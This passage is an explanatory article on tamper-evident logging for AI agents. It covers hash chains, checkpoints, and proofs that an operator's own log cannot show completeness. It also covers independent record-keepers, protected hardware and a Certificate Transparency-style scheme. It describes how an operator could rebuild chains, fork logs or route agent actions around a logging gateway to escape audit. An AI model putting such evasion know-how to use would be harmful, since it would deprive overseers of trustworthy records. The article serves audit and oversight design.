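# What tamper-evident logs cannot show: false entries and omitted actions

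## How a tamper-evident log works and what a successful check means

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets a checker detect whether anyone has changed or removed an entry since it was written. Cryptographers developed such logs in the 1990s for machines that an attacker might take over, such as electronic wallets and computers that monitor a network for intruders. Engineers now propose the same construction for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to place orders, send email and run commands. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) drafts a standard format in which every record carries a fingerprint of the record before it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working gateway that keeps its decisions on agents' tool calls in a log of this kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act adds to the demand for logs by requiring high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. It does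 not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

The organisation that runs an agent, called its operator, usually also keeps the agent's log. The harness, which is the software that runs the model as an agent and carries out its tool calls, writes the entries. A successful check of the log establishes integrity, meaning that the entries have not changed since the harness wrote them. It does not show that the entries were true when written or that every action was logged.

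### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's format, gives 64 hexadecimal characters however long the input is. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint (a collision) or work out an unknown input from its fingerprint.

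A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes. But Mih (2026) notes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that signing records individually gives no protection against someone quietly deleting a record or creating one after the fact.

A hash chain ties the records together. Each entry gets a fingerprint that depends on its own content and on the fingerprint before it:

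h_k = H(h_(k-1) || entry_k)

Here H is the hash function, entry_k is the k-th entry, h_k is its fingerprint, and the two bars mean joining data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0. Since h_2 is computed from h_1, and h_3 from h_2, the last fingerprint depends on everything before it.

In this example, Firm A's purchasing agent sends ten orders in one day to the order service of a supplier, B. For each order, A's harness adds an entry to a chained log. Real fingerprints are too long to follow by eye, so the table below uses a toy hash function. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of units ordered, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0. The third column shows the fingerprints the harness stored that day. The fourth shows what the same calculation gives if somebody later changes entry 3 from 250 units to 25.

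| Entry | Units ordered | Fingerprint stored that day | Fingerprint if entry 3 reads 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 789 | 789 |
| 3 | 250 | 781 | 556 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 295 | 299 |
| 5 | 85 | 257 | 381 |
| 6 | 300 | 291 | 147 |
| 7 | 900 | 948 | 472 |
| 8 | 40 | 515 | 714 |
| 9 | 500 | 513 | 700 |
| 10 | 150 | 101 | 913 |

Suppose an employee changes the 250 to 25 and touches nothing else. A checker recomputes from the top. Entries 1 and 2 match, but at entry 3 the calculation gives 556 and the log holds 781, so the check fails. If the employee had also overwritten 781 with 556, entry 3 would pass, but each such repair makes the next entry fail. Entry 4 would then fail because the calculation gives 299 and the log holds 295.

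(The toy function would be useless in practice. An order of 1,247 units in place of 250 also gives 781, which is a collision anyone can find with a pencil. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, state the usual assumption that an attacker can neither find collisions nor forge signatures, and everything below rests on it.)

### Rebuilding the chain, and the checkpoint that exposes it

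The employee can do better by recomputing the hash of every entry from 3 to 10. These eight short calculations turn the third column into the fourth, and the altered log then passes every test that a checker can run on it. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can rebuild the whole chain.

Signatures or secret keys make undetected tampering harder only for people who lack the key. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this limit for the audit log in *BioFirewall*, a system that screens AI-generated genome-editing plans. Chaining the entries under a key would expose tampering by an intruder who can write to the store but lacks the key. In their release, though, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and can rewrite the entries from any point and recompute the rest.

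The remedy is a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, kept by another party where the log's writer cannot change it. For a chain, the last fingerprint and the number of entries are enough. If Firm A sends its outside auditor the pair "10 entries, 101" at the end of the day, the auditor can detect the rebuilt log because it ends in 913. Kodathala likewise accepts that someone with full control of the gateway's database can rewrite all of it, and that the rewrite can be detected only if an outside party holds the end of the chain.

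The number of entries matters because of truncation, the removal of the latest entries. If entries 9 and 10 are deleted from A's log, the other eight still form a valid chain, ending in 515, because "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues write. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, observe that an intruder would naturally target the latest entries, since they date from just before the break-in. An auditor who holds "10 entries, 101" can see that two are missing.

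A checkpoint is a few lines of text. The example in the specification *tlog cosignature* contains a log's name, the number of entries (20,852,163) and one fingerprint. An outside witness adds the time and a signature. A writer could keep two versions of the log, each a valid chain, and show one to its auditor and the other to a court. Mih therefore requires a witness that vouches for continuity to remember the last checkpoint it accepted from a log and to refuse a new one that does not extend it. A witness that the log's own operator runs does not count.

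*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much the outside copy adds. The researchers planted changes at ten positions in a synthetic agent log of 10,000 entries. With the hash chain alone, their verifier detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those at the last entry because no entry follows it. It also missed every fork, in which a second recorder produces a different but internally valid history from some point onward. When they compared the log with fingerprints stored on a public blockchain, they detected all the changes, including the forks. The fork result matters most for Firm A because a fork comes closest to a firm rebuilding its own chain.

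A checkpoint does not protect entries written after it. If A sends one at noon, after entry 5, it can still rewrite entries 6 to 10 until it sends the next. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window at little cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that a blockchain checkpoint every 100 entries would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. For an agent that acts once a second, that leaves a window of 100 seconds.

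To confirm that an old entry in a hash chain belongs to the log behind a checkpoint, a checker must recompute every link between the entry and the checkpoint. A Merkle tree shortens this work. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains. This fingerprint, called the root, serves as the checkpoint. To prove that order 3 is among the first eight, A hands over order 3 and three fingerprints: one for order 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The checker combines them and compares the result with the root. Crosby and Wallach extended the idea so that a short proof can also show that a later root continues the same history as an earlier one. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype proved that an event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need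 800 megabytes. The root commits to the same entries as the chain does, whatever those entries contain.

### What the founding designs promised

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, promised that an attacker who captures the machine that keeps a log cannot read the entries made before the capture, and cannot alter or destroy them without detection.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the earlier conference version, explain the mechanism. The machine begins with a secret that it shares with a trusted server. It uses the secret to compute an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the secret to get a new one, and erases the old. It repeats this at every entry. An attacker who arrives after entry 5 finds only the secret for entry 6, and since nobody can run a hash backwards, the codes for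 entries 1 to 5 are out of reach. (The tail was a weak spot even so. Ma and Tsudik later showed that an attacker could cut off entries not yet sent to the server, because the server did not know how many there should be.)

The guarantee does not cover entries written after an attacker captures the machine. From then on, in Schneier and Kelsey's words, the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". They also point out that an attack may succeed without leaving any entry, so a clean log cannot prove that the machine was uncompromised at a given time, and that a careful attacker might log a made-up attack hours after the real one.

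Crosby and Wallach made a harsher assumption, that the party storing the log is dishonest from the start. Their design has clients, who create events, a logger, who stores them, and auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. A client that adds an event receives a signed checkpoint and immediately passes it to the auditors. After that, the logger cannot hide or alter the event undetected, even if the client later colludes with it. This protection depends on the auditors, because a logger who knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint can tamper freely with the entries it covers.

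Crosby and Wallach's design still requires trust at one point, because clients must behave correctly while they insert an event. They concede in the paper that "a malicious client could insert garbage", and their conference slides list the system's inability to keep junk out of the log among its limitations. At Firm A the client is the harness, so the design depends on A's own software to record correctly what A's own agent did.

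### Three ways a record can be wrong

A log may be wrong because someone changed or removed an entry after it was written, because the harness wrote a false entry, such as one for an action that never took place, or because an action was never logged. Hash chains and checkpoints make later changes and removals detectable, and a successful check against a sufficiently recent checkpoint rules them out. The check does not detect entries that were false when written or actions that were never logged.

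Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record). Zhao borrows this distinction and proves, under an explicit model, that one writer's log cannot by itself support a claim of completeness. Mih applies the same distinction to checkpoints. A witness sees fingerprints, not the entries, so its signature is no evidence that an entry is accurate or that the producer added every record to the log.

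In another version of the ten-order day, B still receives exactly what the first table lists, but the harness makes two mistakes as it writes the log. It enters order 4 as 400 units instead of 4,000, and it leaves out order 7, which was for 900 units. The harness numbers entries as it writes them, so the missing order leaves no gap in the numbering.

| Entry in A's log | Units in A's log | Fingerprint | What the agent sent to B |
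|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | Order 1: 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 789 | Order 2: 60 |
| 3 | 250 | 781 | Order 3: 250 |
| 4 | 400 | 683 | Order 4: 4,000 |
| 5 | 85 | 321 | Order 5: 85 |
| 6 | 300 | 281 | Order 6: 300 |
| none | none | none | Order 7: 900 |
| 7 | 40 | 775 | Order 8: 40 |
| 8 | 500 | 597 | Order 9: 500 |
| 9 | 150 | 711 | Order 10: 150 |

At the end of the day, A sends its auditor the checkpoint "9 entries, 711". A month later, the auditor recomputes the chain and finds that every fingerprint matches, the count is nine, and the last value is 711. The log has not changed since A wrote it, but it records 4,500 fewer units than A's agent ordered.

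## Why a valid log can still be false or incomplete

Suppose Firm A limits its agent to 800 units per order and tells its auditor that every order the agent sent that day was within the limit. The auditor has the nine-entry log, in which the largest order is for 500 units, and the checkpoint "9 entries, 711". At least three different sequences of events would have produced exactly this evidence.

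| What A's agent sent to B | A's log | Auditor's checkpoint | Was every order within 800 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine orders in the log | Nine entries, largest 500 | 9 entries, 711 | Yes |
| The nine orders in the log and one for 900 | Nine entries, largest 500 | 9 entries, 711 | No |
| Nine orders, the fourth for 4,000 but entered as 400 | Nine entries, largest 500 | 9 entries, 711 | No |

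The actual events combine the last two rows. The auditor cannot discover this by checking the log more carefully, because the log and the checkpoint are the same in every row. Zhao's proof about single-writer logs generalises this example.

### Identical records, different histories

According to Zhao, an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if the parties settle four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. An auditor can't check "Our agent is safe" because it leaves all four unspecified.

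Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action broke the policy. It is supported if each action complied and there is evidence that the records capture every such action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The proof uses a simple model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported"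 only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

In Lemma 1, a claim holds in one world and fails in another, but the rule receives the same records in both. It must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim fails, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it holds, so a sound rule has to answer "undecidable".

Corollary 1 applies Lemma 1 to missing entries. A sound rule can never return "supported" if a further violation could always have occurred without changing any independent record it uses. An auditor who has only A's own log is in this position. If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong verdict. If the claim is true, the records would be the same had there been one more order that day, for 900 units, that the harness left out. The claim would then be false, so Lemma 1 applies.

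Corollary 3 shows that, under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and even independently held checkpoints of A's entries cannot justify "supported", because an order that never entered the log changes neither the entries nor their fingerprints. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a harness's hash chain passed verification despite planted omissions and fabrications. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, relies on Zhao's result.

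An auditor might object that this standard is too strict. A sound rule must never be wrong in any possible world, whereas financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao leaves sampling and error tolerance aside. Someone who has tested A's harness thoroughly can reasonably think a missing order unlikely, but because of the tests, not the hash chain.

### False entries

In Zhao's model, the audited party can omit actions but cannot invent them, so the model does not cover the last row of the table, where the harness wrote 400 for an order of 4,000. The argument also holds if the party can write false entries. This adds possible worlds and removes none, so a rule that could not safely return "supported" before still cannot.

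Some other claims become undecidable too, such as the claim that A's agent sent the order for 250 units in entry 3. In Zhao's model, the entry proves that the agent sent the order, because a party never records an action it did not take. Without that assumption, the harness may have invented the order, and A's log would be the same either way.

Zhao's Corollary 2 in effect covers one kind of false entry, the invented approval. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, and only the audited party records the approvals. Its records could be the same even if nobody had approved anything, so no sound rule can return "supported". An operator is probably more tempted to invent an approval than an order.

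### Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

A single authenticated exception can refute a claim about every action. If B produces a genuine order from A's agent for 4,000 units, A's claim that its agent stayed within the 800-unit limit that day is false. A genuine order for 60 units, or even eight such orders, would not prove the claim, because the agent may have sent others.

Zhao's Proposition 1 covers refutation for policies that require permission. Suppose the records show an action that needed a grant (a recorded permission), and the log of grants is complete for the relevant period but contains none that covers the action. Then "contradicted" is correct in every world with these records. The action took place, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions, and a complete log would contain any grant that covered it. If false entries are possible,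 proving that the action took place requires an outside record, because the party's own entry is no longer enough.

The auditor can therefore refute a claim by pointing to a missing permission only if they know that the log of permissions is complete, and can support a claim only if they know that no action is missing.

Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, argue that knowing nothing is missing requires a justified list of the records that were due, based on what triggered each one. A list compiled from the records that arrived would leave out any that were missing. An absent record does not always mean an omission. If A's harness refused an order before sending it, no delivery record was due. But the auditor needs positive evidence of the refusal and cannot infer it from the lack of a delivery record.

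### The March email case

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a case invented for teaching, without running an agent. In the case, a firm's document agent may read one folder of case files, summarize it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

Zhao rewrites this as a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a permission, called a grant, from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

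Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. Zhao then considers the claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true.

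In State B, all three records agree about one email, tx-19. The authorization server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, to the approved recipient and with an attachment whose hash matched. This email met the policy, but verifying the claim about March requires the same match for every other delivery.

State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. By Proposition 1, this one email contradicts the claim about the whole month. The verdict means only that the approval P-7 requires did not exist; the user may well have meant to send the email.

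In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. A storage migration destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so it would be wrong to call the email a violation. The auditor marks it undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing. The missing identifier is one example of an entry with too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao extends, distinguishes whether a log has an entry for an action from whether that entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. For example, a log may record that an agent called a database but omit the query and the result, so nobody can tell from the entry what the agent did there.

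State E comes closest to Firm A's position. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and records three external emails with attachments. The gateway shows four from the agent's account. Zhao's possible explanations are that the agent sent the fourth email by a route its log does not cover, that the log dropped the entry, or that a person used the same account. Since nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, the auditor cannot rule out that someone later removed a fourth entry and rebuilt the chain.

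An outside checkpoint taken soon after each email would remove only the suspicion that someone rebuilt the log later. The auditor would still need to know who sent the fourth email, and the gateway logged an account that both people and the agent could use. Zhao therefore leaves the email undecidable until another record, such as an identifier of the program that connected to the gateway, shows the sender. The authorization server holds no matching grant, so if the agent sent the email and the grant log is complete for that period, the email contradicts the claim just as tx-23 does. Without the gateway's record, the auditor would have seen three entries and a successful check, and would have had no reason to look for a fourth email.

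### What sequence numbers catch

The operator of a single log can still make some errors and lies harder, most simply by numbering the entries. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a log format for AI systems and robots that often cannot reach an outside witness. Each entry's number must be exactly one higher than the last, and a checker must report a gap even if all the hashes link up. This rule catches someone who deletes entries 4 to 6 and rebuilds the chain without renumbering it, because the numbers then jump from 3 to 7. If the person also renumbers the entries, the auditor again needs a checkpoint to detect the deletion.

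Numbering cannot reveal an action that never received a number, such as order 7. Wu and Zhang find the same limit in two established internet standards. RFC 5848 describes how to sign and number system log messages so that a receiver can detect a lost one, but it does not specify which events must produce a message. Under RFC 9162, the standard for public logs of website certificates, a log's operator promises to include a certificate within a set time, but the promise covers only certificates that somebody submitted.

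A crash can also truncate a log without leaving a gap. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and records those decisions in a numbered hash chain. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before it was on disk, then killed the database. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the service had already sent to its clients, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still verified, with no gaps in its numbering. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with the clients' record of what they had received.

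A log can lose its newest entries through an accident or an attack. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) discusses attackers who crash a machine on purpose, because the crash destroys new entries that have not yet reached storage. An auditor who finds the end of a log missing may be unable to tell whether the loss was deliberate.

A recorder can report the losses it detects. In PALA-1, an overloaded recorder may drop ordinary entries, but it must then add an entry giving the number dropped and the period. The entry in the format's published example reports 400 records dropped over 12 seconds. Sharif requires a recovery entry after a crash and recommends closing each session with an entry giving its record count. These entries help an honest operator, but they will not report order 7 as lost if the harness never detected it or the operator is dishonest.

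### What "nothing happened" entries catch

Most audit software writes an entry only when something happens. The internet draft *Decision Records* (2026) observes that such software cannot record that a permitted action did not happen. An hour with no entries in A's log could mean that the agent sent no orders, that the harness had crashed, or that the harness left orders out.

Regular entries help an auditor distinguish a quiet period from an outage. Suppose A's harness must write an entry every five minutes, even if it only records "no orders from 14:00 to 14:05". If the harness stops, so do the entries, and an auditor who knows the schedule can see when the outage began and ended.

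Empty entries also make an omission easier to prove. If order 7 went out at 14:02 and A's log has no entry for it, A can say that the entry was delayed or lost. If the log contains "no orders from 14:00 to 14:05", a single authenticated copy of the order from B proves that entry false. But someone has to produce that copy, because the false entry is numbered, chained and covered by a checkpoint like any other. The entry may also be false by accident, if a fault keeps the harness from detecting the order.

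### What frequent checkpoints catch

Frequent checkpoints force the writer to decide early what the log will contain. If A gives its auditor a checkpoint only at the end of the month, it can wait to see whether anyone questions order 7 and then hand over whichever version of the log suits it. If A sends a checkpoint every five minutes, the harness must decide whether to include the order within minutes of sending that order.

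At that point A may not know which version it will want later. Suppose it omits order 7 to stay within the 800-unit limit, and B then fails to deliver the 900 units. A now needs the entry it left out, but can add it only after entries that earlier checkpoints already cover, so the auditor can see that it was added late. Omitting an entry this early is risky, so fewer people will try it.

A may have reason to falsify the log from the start, however. An order above the limit embarrasses A as soon as the agent sends it, so A could program the harness to omit all orders above 800 units and still send every checkpoint on time. Accidental software faults can also be committed on time. A harness that mistakenly records 4,000 as 400 commits to the wrong figure within five minutes.

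A could also keep two logs, one with order 7 and one without, obtain checkpoints for both under different names, and later show the auditor only the convenient one. A witness that stores the last checkpoint of each log would not detect this, because each log correctly extends its own history. To prevent this, A must tell the auditor in advance which log covers the agent, and the auditor must refuse any other.

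Corollary 3 applies to all of these measures. Numbers and empty entries are also statements by the audited party, and a checkpoint establishes when the party committed to them. The party could have written the same entries on the same schedule whether or not the agent sent one more order.

### Writing the entry before the action

The remaining option for a single writer is to log each action before it happens. In PALA-1, the recorder should enter a tool call when it passes the call on for execution, and enter the result separately. If there is a crash in between, a reader can see a call without a result. Sharif requires high-risk systems to make such an entry before every action that moves money or changes anything outside the system.

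Shaw's service goes further and gives no permission until the entry is safely stored. Shaw ran 70 tests with the database's normal, durable setting, covering 13 kinds of fault as well as normal operation. Across 155,946 requests, no decision that a client received was missing from the log. The design guards well against crashes, but it limits speed. On the one laptop Shaw used, a single customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became too long.

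Advance entries also cause the opposite error. In Shaw's tests, the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the two-second timeout in the service's standard client software. If the client is set to refuse a call when it gets no answer in time, the log shows permission for an action that did not take place. An entry for a permitted order is therefore weak evidence that the agent sent it.

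Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every tool call goes through the service. The second assumption can fail without any dishonesty. Sparysh and Verteletskyi report that a widely used agent program can arrange its tool use with the model in ordinary text and then run the tools itself. Their recorder, which sits between the program and the model, receives only conversation text and logs no tool call. To catch such an action, an auditor needs a record from a point the action must pass through, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's case.

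## Choosing a second record-keeper that every action must reach

Zhao notes that, by default, only the agent's own side records each action. An auditor checking Firm A's nine-entry log therefore needs another record of the same orders, and its source matters. In the experiment Zhao cites, a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 planted errors that the harness's hash chain had missed.

A designer can ask of any candidate whether the audited party could alter its record and whether an action could avoid it. If A can edit the other record, it adds little to A's own log, because A can leave order 7 out of both. If some orders never reach the other record, the auditor can use it to confirm the orders it contains but learns nothing about the rest.

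### The requirement that a monitor always be invoked

In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. He required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. "Always invoked" means that programs cannot reach data or devices without going through the monitor.

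The same requirement applies to a component that only keeps records. Suppose A sends its orders through a gateway that logs them, but the agent's machine can also connect to B directly. The gateway's log may be accurate and still lack order 7. Nobody can discover the missing order from the log alone, because whether an action can bypass the gateway depends on the system around it.

An auditor therefore has to examine the routes. If a firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those to the gateway, and only the gateway holds the password that B's order service requires, an order has to go through the gateway. The auditor can test this by trying to send an order another way. Zhao's proofs establish only that an independent record is necessary. Other conditions must also hold for it to be sufficient, such as that no action can bypass the gateway.

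### Six candidates, from the harness outwards

The table lists the possible record-keepers for Firm A's agent, starting with the closest. Control of the keys matters because whoever holds a record-keeper's signing key can sign a replacement record.

| Record-keeper | What reaches it | What does not reach it | Who controls its keys | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool calls it carries out, with their details and results | Later actions of programs that a tool call started; what happens to an order after sending | A | None beyond A's existing records |
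| Logger in protected hardware | Events that other software on the machine passes to it | Events that this software leaves out | The protected hardware, which keeps them from A's staff | Low: auditors receive copies of entries |
| A's gateway | Requests that pass through it, with their contents if it can decrypt them | Requests by another route; actions on the agent's own machine | The team that runs it, usually inside A | Moderate: a second team can read the agent's traffic |
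| Model provider | Prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls it requests, and results sent back to it | Whether the harness carried out a call; work done with other models | The provider | High: an outside company may keep prompts that contain customers' documents |
| Receiving service, B | Requests the agent sends to B, and B's response | The agent's dealings with anyone else; actions inside A | B | Low for A, since B already has the orders; an audit also exposes B's business |
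| Person or firm affected | Effects they notice, such as a delivery or a charge | Effects they do not notice; often, which agent caused them | Usually nobody, as they rarely sign records | High for them: they must disclose their own affairs |

Whether A could alter its gateway's log depends on whom the auditor distrusts. Zhao's model treats a gateway run by another team at A as independent. That is reasonable if the auditor is worried about a faulty harness or a careless project team, but not if the auditor suspects A's management, because management can tell both teams to leave out large orders from the start.

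A gateway need not slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But such a checkpoint can observe only what happens within the agent's runtime, so it can miss actions that another program takes on the same machine.

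**The model provider.** If A's agent uses a model that another company runs, that company has its own copy of the model's request for an order of 4,000 units, regardless of what the harness later writes in A's log. A cannot alter that copy, but it can influence what goes into it, because the harness writes the prompts and reports the results. A can have the harness report an order that never went out, or change the quantity after the model has specified it. The provider's record is therefore good evidence of what the model requested, but not of what the agent did. A could also avoid this record by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

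B, the service that receives the orders, has a record of order 4 for 4,000 units and order 7 for 900, and A cannot change that record without B's help. Every order to B must reach B, so B is the best witness to what A's agent ordered from it. But A may have other suppliers. The auditor needs records from all of them to check a claim about every order, and A's own list of suppliers may be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* makes a similar point about work that crosses several firms, where each may hold only part of the record.

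B also has its own interests. A supplier that wants to charge for 4,000 units has a reason to record 4,000, whatever the agent ordered. An auditor should therefore prefer a record that contains the order with A's signature, or a receipt B signed at the time, to a table B exports months later.

**The person or firm affected.** Zhao points out that financial auditors already ask third parties for confirmations and trace them into a company's books to find missing entries. An auditor of A could ask the warehouse that received the goods. Its staff would remember a lorry arriving with 4,000 units when they expected 400, but they might not notice a cancelled order. Someone whom an agent quietly removed from a mailing list would have nothing to report. People affected by an action are useful sources because they have no part in A's record-keeping, but the auditor can rarely know that all of them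 have answered.

To check a claim about orders to B, the auditor should ask B. For a claim about all external email, the auditor can't ask the recipients without knowing who they are, so a gateway that another team runs is the better choice. Actions inside A, such as deleting files, may leave no trace with anyone outside A, so the options are a gateway or file service that another team runs, or a logger in protected hardware.

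Every extra record is also another copy of possibly sensitive data. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed to reach a verdict in the second record, and limiting who can access it and how long it is kept. To check A's 800-unit limit, the second record-keeper needs the agent's identity, the order number, the time and the quantity, but not prices or delivery addresses.

### What protected hardware can show

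Some processors can set aside a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) puts a logger in an enclave. When the operating system reports an event, code in the enclave adds it to a running hash. When another machine on the network requests an audit, the enclave signs the hash with a key that never leaves the enclave in readable form. On intensive workloads, the logger increased running time by 2 to 7 percent over unprotected logging.

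The researchers replayed a recorded attack in which an intruder takes full control of a machine and then erases its logs. Other machines had already copied everything except the last two seconds before the takeover, which were lost. The next audit exposed the tampering three seconds later. This is a strong result against an intruder who tries to cover their tracks.

Firm A is in a different position, because it controls the machine from the start. An auditor can establish which logging code ran by checking that the signing key belongs to an enclave containing a particular program. That code hashes whatever messages the rest of the machine passes to it. If A's harness passes "order 4, 400 units", the enclave signs a hash that covers 400. If the harness passes nothing about order 7, the enclave doesn't hash that order. Paccagnella and colleagues, like Schneier and Kelsey before them, accept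 that whoever fully controls a machine chooses which events it logs.

If the machine loses power before the enclave saves its state, the next audit fails just as it would after a deliberate attempt to stop the logger. The administrator needs other evidence, such as data from the power supply, to tell an accident from an attack.

An enclave is more useful when it holds something the action requires. Suppose B accepts orders from A only if they are signed with a key inside the enclave, and the code there logs each order before signing it. A's harness then can't place an order with B without sending it through the logger. The auditor must still trust the processor and the enclave's code, but needs to trust the harness much less. This protection comes from B rejecting all other orders, and it also works without special hardware.

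### How Certificate Transparency makes unlogged certificates useless

Most second records reveal an omission only afterwards, if somebody compares the two records. A stronger remedy is to make an action ineffective unless it is logged. Web browsers already do this with certificates.

A certificate is a signed file that ties a website's domain name to a public key, so that a browser can tell the real site from an impostor. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them. An authority that makes a mistake, or that an intruder takes over, can issue a certificate for somebody else's site. After an intruder did this at the authority DigiNotar in 2011, engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public, tamper-evident logs of certificates. The Certificate Transparency project describes the process in roughly these steps:

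1. A website's owner requests a certificate. The authority checks that the owner has the right to one and prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the certificate and an extra marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority submits the precertificate to public logs.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to include it within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the owner.
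5. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the promises and refuses a certificate that lacks them.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the logs and alert owners to new certificates for their domains.

The final certificate has to contain the logs' promises, but a log can give a promise only after a submission, so the authority submits a precertificate first. The logs return promises so that nobody has to wait for inclusion. Authorities issue certificates in seconds, and a delay of up to 24 hours would be an emergency for a live site whose certificate had just expired, as the security blog Educated Guesswork explains.

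A promise is weaker than an entry because a log's operator could sign one and never add the certificate, so browsers require more than one promise. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days must normally contain promises from two different logs, and a longer-lived one must contain promises from three. At least two must come from different log operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when Chrome checks. Safari also requires at least two promises. Firefox has required logging since version 135 on desktop computers and version 145 on Android, according to *Certificate Transparency*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers.

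Until recently an authority could still issue an unlogged certificate, though these browsers would reject it. DigiCert (2026), a certificate authority, let customers keep certificates out of the logs to hide a domain name for privacy, branding or network security. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) closed this option for the authorities that Chrome trusts. Since 15 June 2026 they must record each precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. Customers who want to keep a name secret can still use private certificates, which do not need the trust of public browsers.

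If an attacker obtains a certificate for B's website, the main browsers now reject it unless it is in the logs, where B's monitor can find it, usually within a day. But logging a certificate does not make it legitimate, so somebody who knows which certificates B requested has to check the logs. The Certificate Transparency project warns that people often put everything in a log and do nothing further.

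### Services that refuse unlogged requests

An AI service could treat requests the way browsers treat certificates. Suppose B agrees to accept orders from A's agent only if they come with a signed promise from a log that neither A nor B runs. Before sending an order, A's harness submits the order's hash and number to the log under the agent's name. The log returns a signed promise, and the harness attaches it to the order. B hashes the order it receives and refuses the order if the hash does not match the promise.

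B would then have caught both of A's mistakes immediately. Without an entry for order 7, the harness would have had no promise to attach, and B would have refused the order. If the harness had registered order 4 as 400 units but sent an order for 4,000, the hashes would have differed and B would have refused that order too. At the end of the day, the auditor would find ten entries for A's agent in the log, and A would have to produce ten matching orders.

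Some details decide whether this works:

- B must refuse a promise that A has already used, or one entry could cover two identical orders.
- B and the auditor must agree on which logs count, or A could register its large orders in one that the auditor never reads. Chrome deals with this by publishing a list of recognised logs.
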